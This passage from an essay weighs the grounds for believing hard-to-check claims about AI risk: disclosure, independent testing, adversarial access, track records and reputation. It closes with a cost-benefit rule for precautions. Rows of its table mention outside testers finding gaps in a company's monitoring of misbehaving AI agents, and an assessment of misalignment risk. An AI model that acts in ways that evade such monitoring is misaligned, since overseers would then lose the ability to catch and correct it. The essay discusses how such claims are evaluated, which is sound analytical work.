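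| An X-ray laser could destroy the Soviet missile force | Test data and designs | Scientists with clearances | Yes, but mostly in secret | No weapon resulted |
| The NSA's test identifies models that are dangerous hackers | Tasks, threshold and results | The NSA and other agencies | Not by outsiders | Unknown |
| Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment in July 2026 | Examples and internal records | METR, from Anthropic's own report | A serious incident would count against it | METR agreed but found the evidence poor |
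| OpenAI's monitoring would catch a misbehaving AI agent | Models, logs and monitoring systems | METR, Redwood and now Apollo, within OpenAI's limits | Yes, if testers find a way past it | Testers found gaps; OpenAI has since extended the monitoring |

The claims with the clearest outcomes are those whose evidence was eventually released. Once other scientists had the bird flu methods or the botulinum bacteria, the original researchers' motives and reputations hardly mattered. Later disclosure is therefore the best ground for belief. Planned disclosure can help even before it happens, because a speaker who knows that others will check the claim on a fixed date has a reason to be careful.

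Grossman shows that when quality is too hard to verify even after the sale, a seller can offer a warranty against something buyers will notice, such as a car breaking down. An AI company could similarly promise to pay a penalty if outside testers found a capability it had said was absent. The promise would be worth less than a car warranty if the company could prevent the discovery by refusing the testers access.

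Independent testing is the next reason to believe such a claim. Testers with their own materials don't have to wait for a company to publish anything, which is why the UK institute's finding about GPT-6.2 Astra is believable even though nobody else can rerun the test.

Adversarial access generally ranks third, because the company usually decides how far the search can go and how much of the result readers see. For claims about monitoring inside a company, however, it is probably the best evidence available, because outsiders can test little themselves.

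Goldman thinks a track record may be a layperson's best evidence. In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. A sealed report of a software flaw can also be checked later, and such reports are so specific that a long run of correct ones can't be luck. "The risk is low" is much closer to a yes-or-no guess, and a company that underestimates a small risk will probably look right for years.

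Track records rank fourth here because few AI claims have become checkable so far, and a good record on one kind of claim may not carry over to another. Anthropic has a good public record of finding real flaws, but maintainers have often rated those flaws less severe than Claude did.

A statement against the speaker's interest is some evidence of sincerity. The UK institute weakened its own result by admitting a configuration error, and Anthropic accepted extra costs when it put stricter protections on Opus 4. But a sincere speaker can be wrong, and it is often unclear what the speaker's interest is. Anthropic lost sales by withholding Mythos Preview, for example, but it also gained a great deal of attention.

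Reputation alone is the weakest reason to believe a claim that outsiders cannot check. Goldman distinguishes experts from people who are widely believed to be experts, and an outsider may be unable to tell them apart. Edward Teller was a celebrated physicist, and officials who relied on his reputation received a far too optimistic account of the X-ray laser. Reputation may be enough to justify believing a routine claim, but not a surprising one.

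This ranking is a judgement based on a few examples of each ground, and the table can't show how often secret claims are true. The cases are well known because they were important, disputed or unusually well documented, so they would not include a false claim that stayed secret. Even if they were a random sample, two clear failures in ten would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, at 95% confidence.

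### Believing a claim and acting on it

Hardwig accepts that a layperson may have to suspend belief when experts disagree. Nobody can suspend action in the same way, because doing nothing is also a choice. A person can therefore doubt a claim and still reasonably take precautions in case it is true.

In the simplest case, a precaution is worthwhile if the probability that the claim is true is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the harm it would prevent. If the precaution costs a tenth as much as the harm, a probability of 10% is enough, and the reader in the earlier example should have acted before the company announced anything. If it costs half as much, the reader needs a probability of 50%. The announcement alone brings the probability to 43%, which is too low, but even the test that reused the company's method brings it to 60%, which is enough.

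Drastic precautions arguably call for stronger evidence than minor ones. A bank that heard about Mythos Preview in April could install security updates faster without deciding whether the model had found thousands of flaws. Keeping a useful model from the public for a year is a much bigger step, and a company or agency that could cause that with an unsupported warning would have a lot of power over its rivals. Precautions can also do harm. In the botulinum case, withholding the bacteria and the sequence delayed the discovery that an existing antitoxin worked.

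The reply is that waiting can also do harm. If the possible harm is a pandemic, even an expensive precaution may cost only a small fraction of what the pandemic would, so a low probability is enough to justify it. Conclusive evidence might not arrive until the disaster happens. And if nobody may act without strong evidence, a company can avoid restrictions by keeping its evidence secret.

The reply is right about severe harms, but it needs a limit. Someone with no evidence can claim a harm of any size, and the formula would then justify almost any precaution, so both the size and the probability of the harm need support. It also matters who bears the burden of a precaution. Anthropic bore much of it when it put stricter protections on Opus 4, and it could reverse the decision after more testing. If a government restricts a model, the burden falls on users and developers who may never see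 the reasons.

Both sides could accept precautions that start quickly on weak evidence and expire unless someone produces better evidence. To extend a restriction, a government would have to persuade a judge or a panel of cleared reviewers. A company's safeguards, by contrast, should stay in place until the company has shown outside testers that the model is safe without them.
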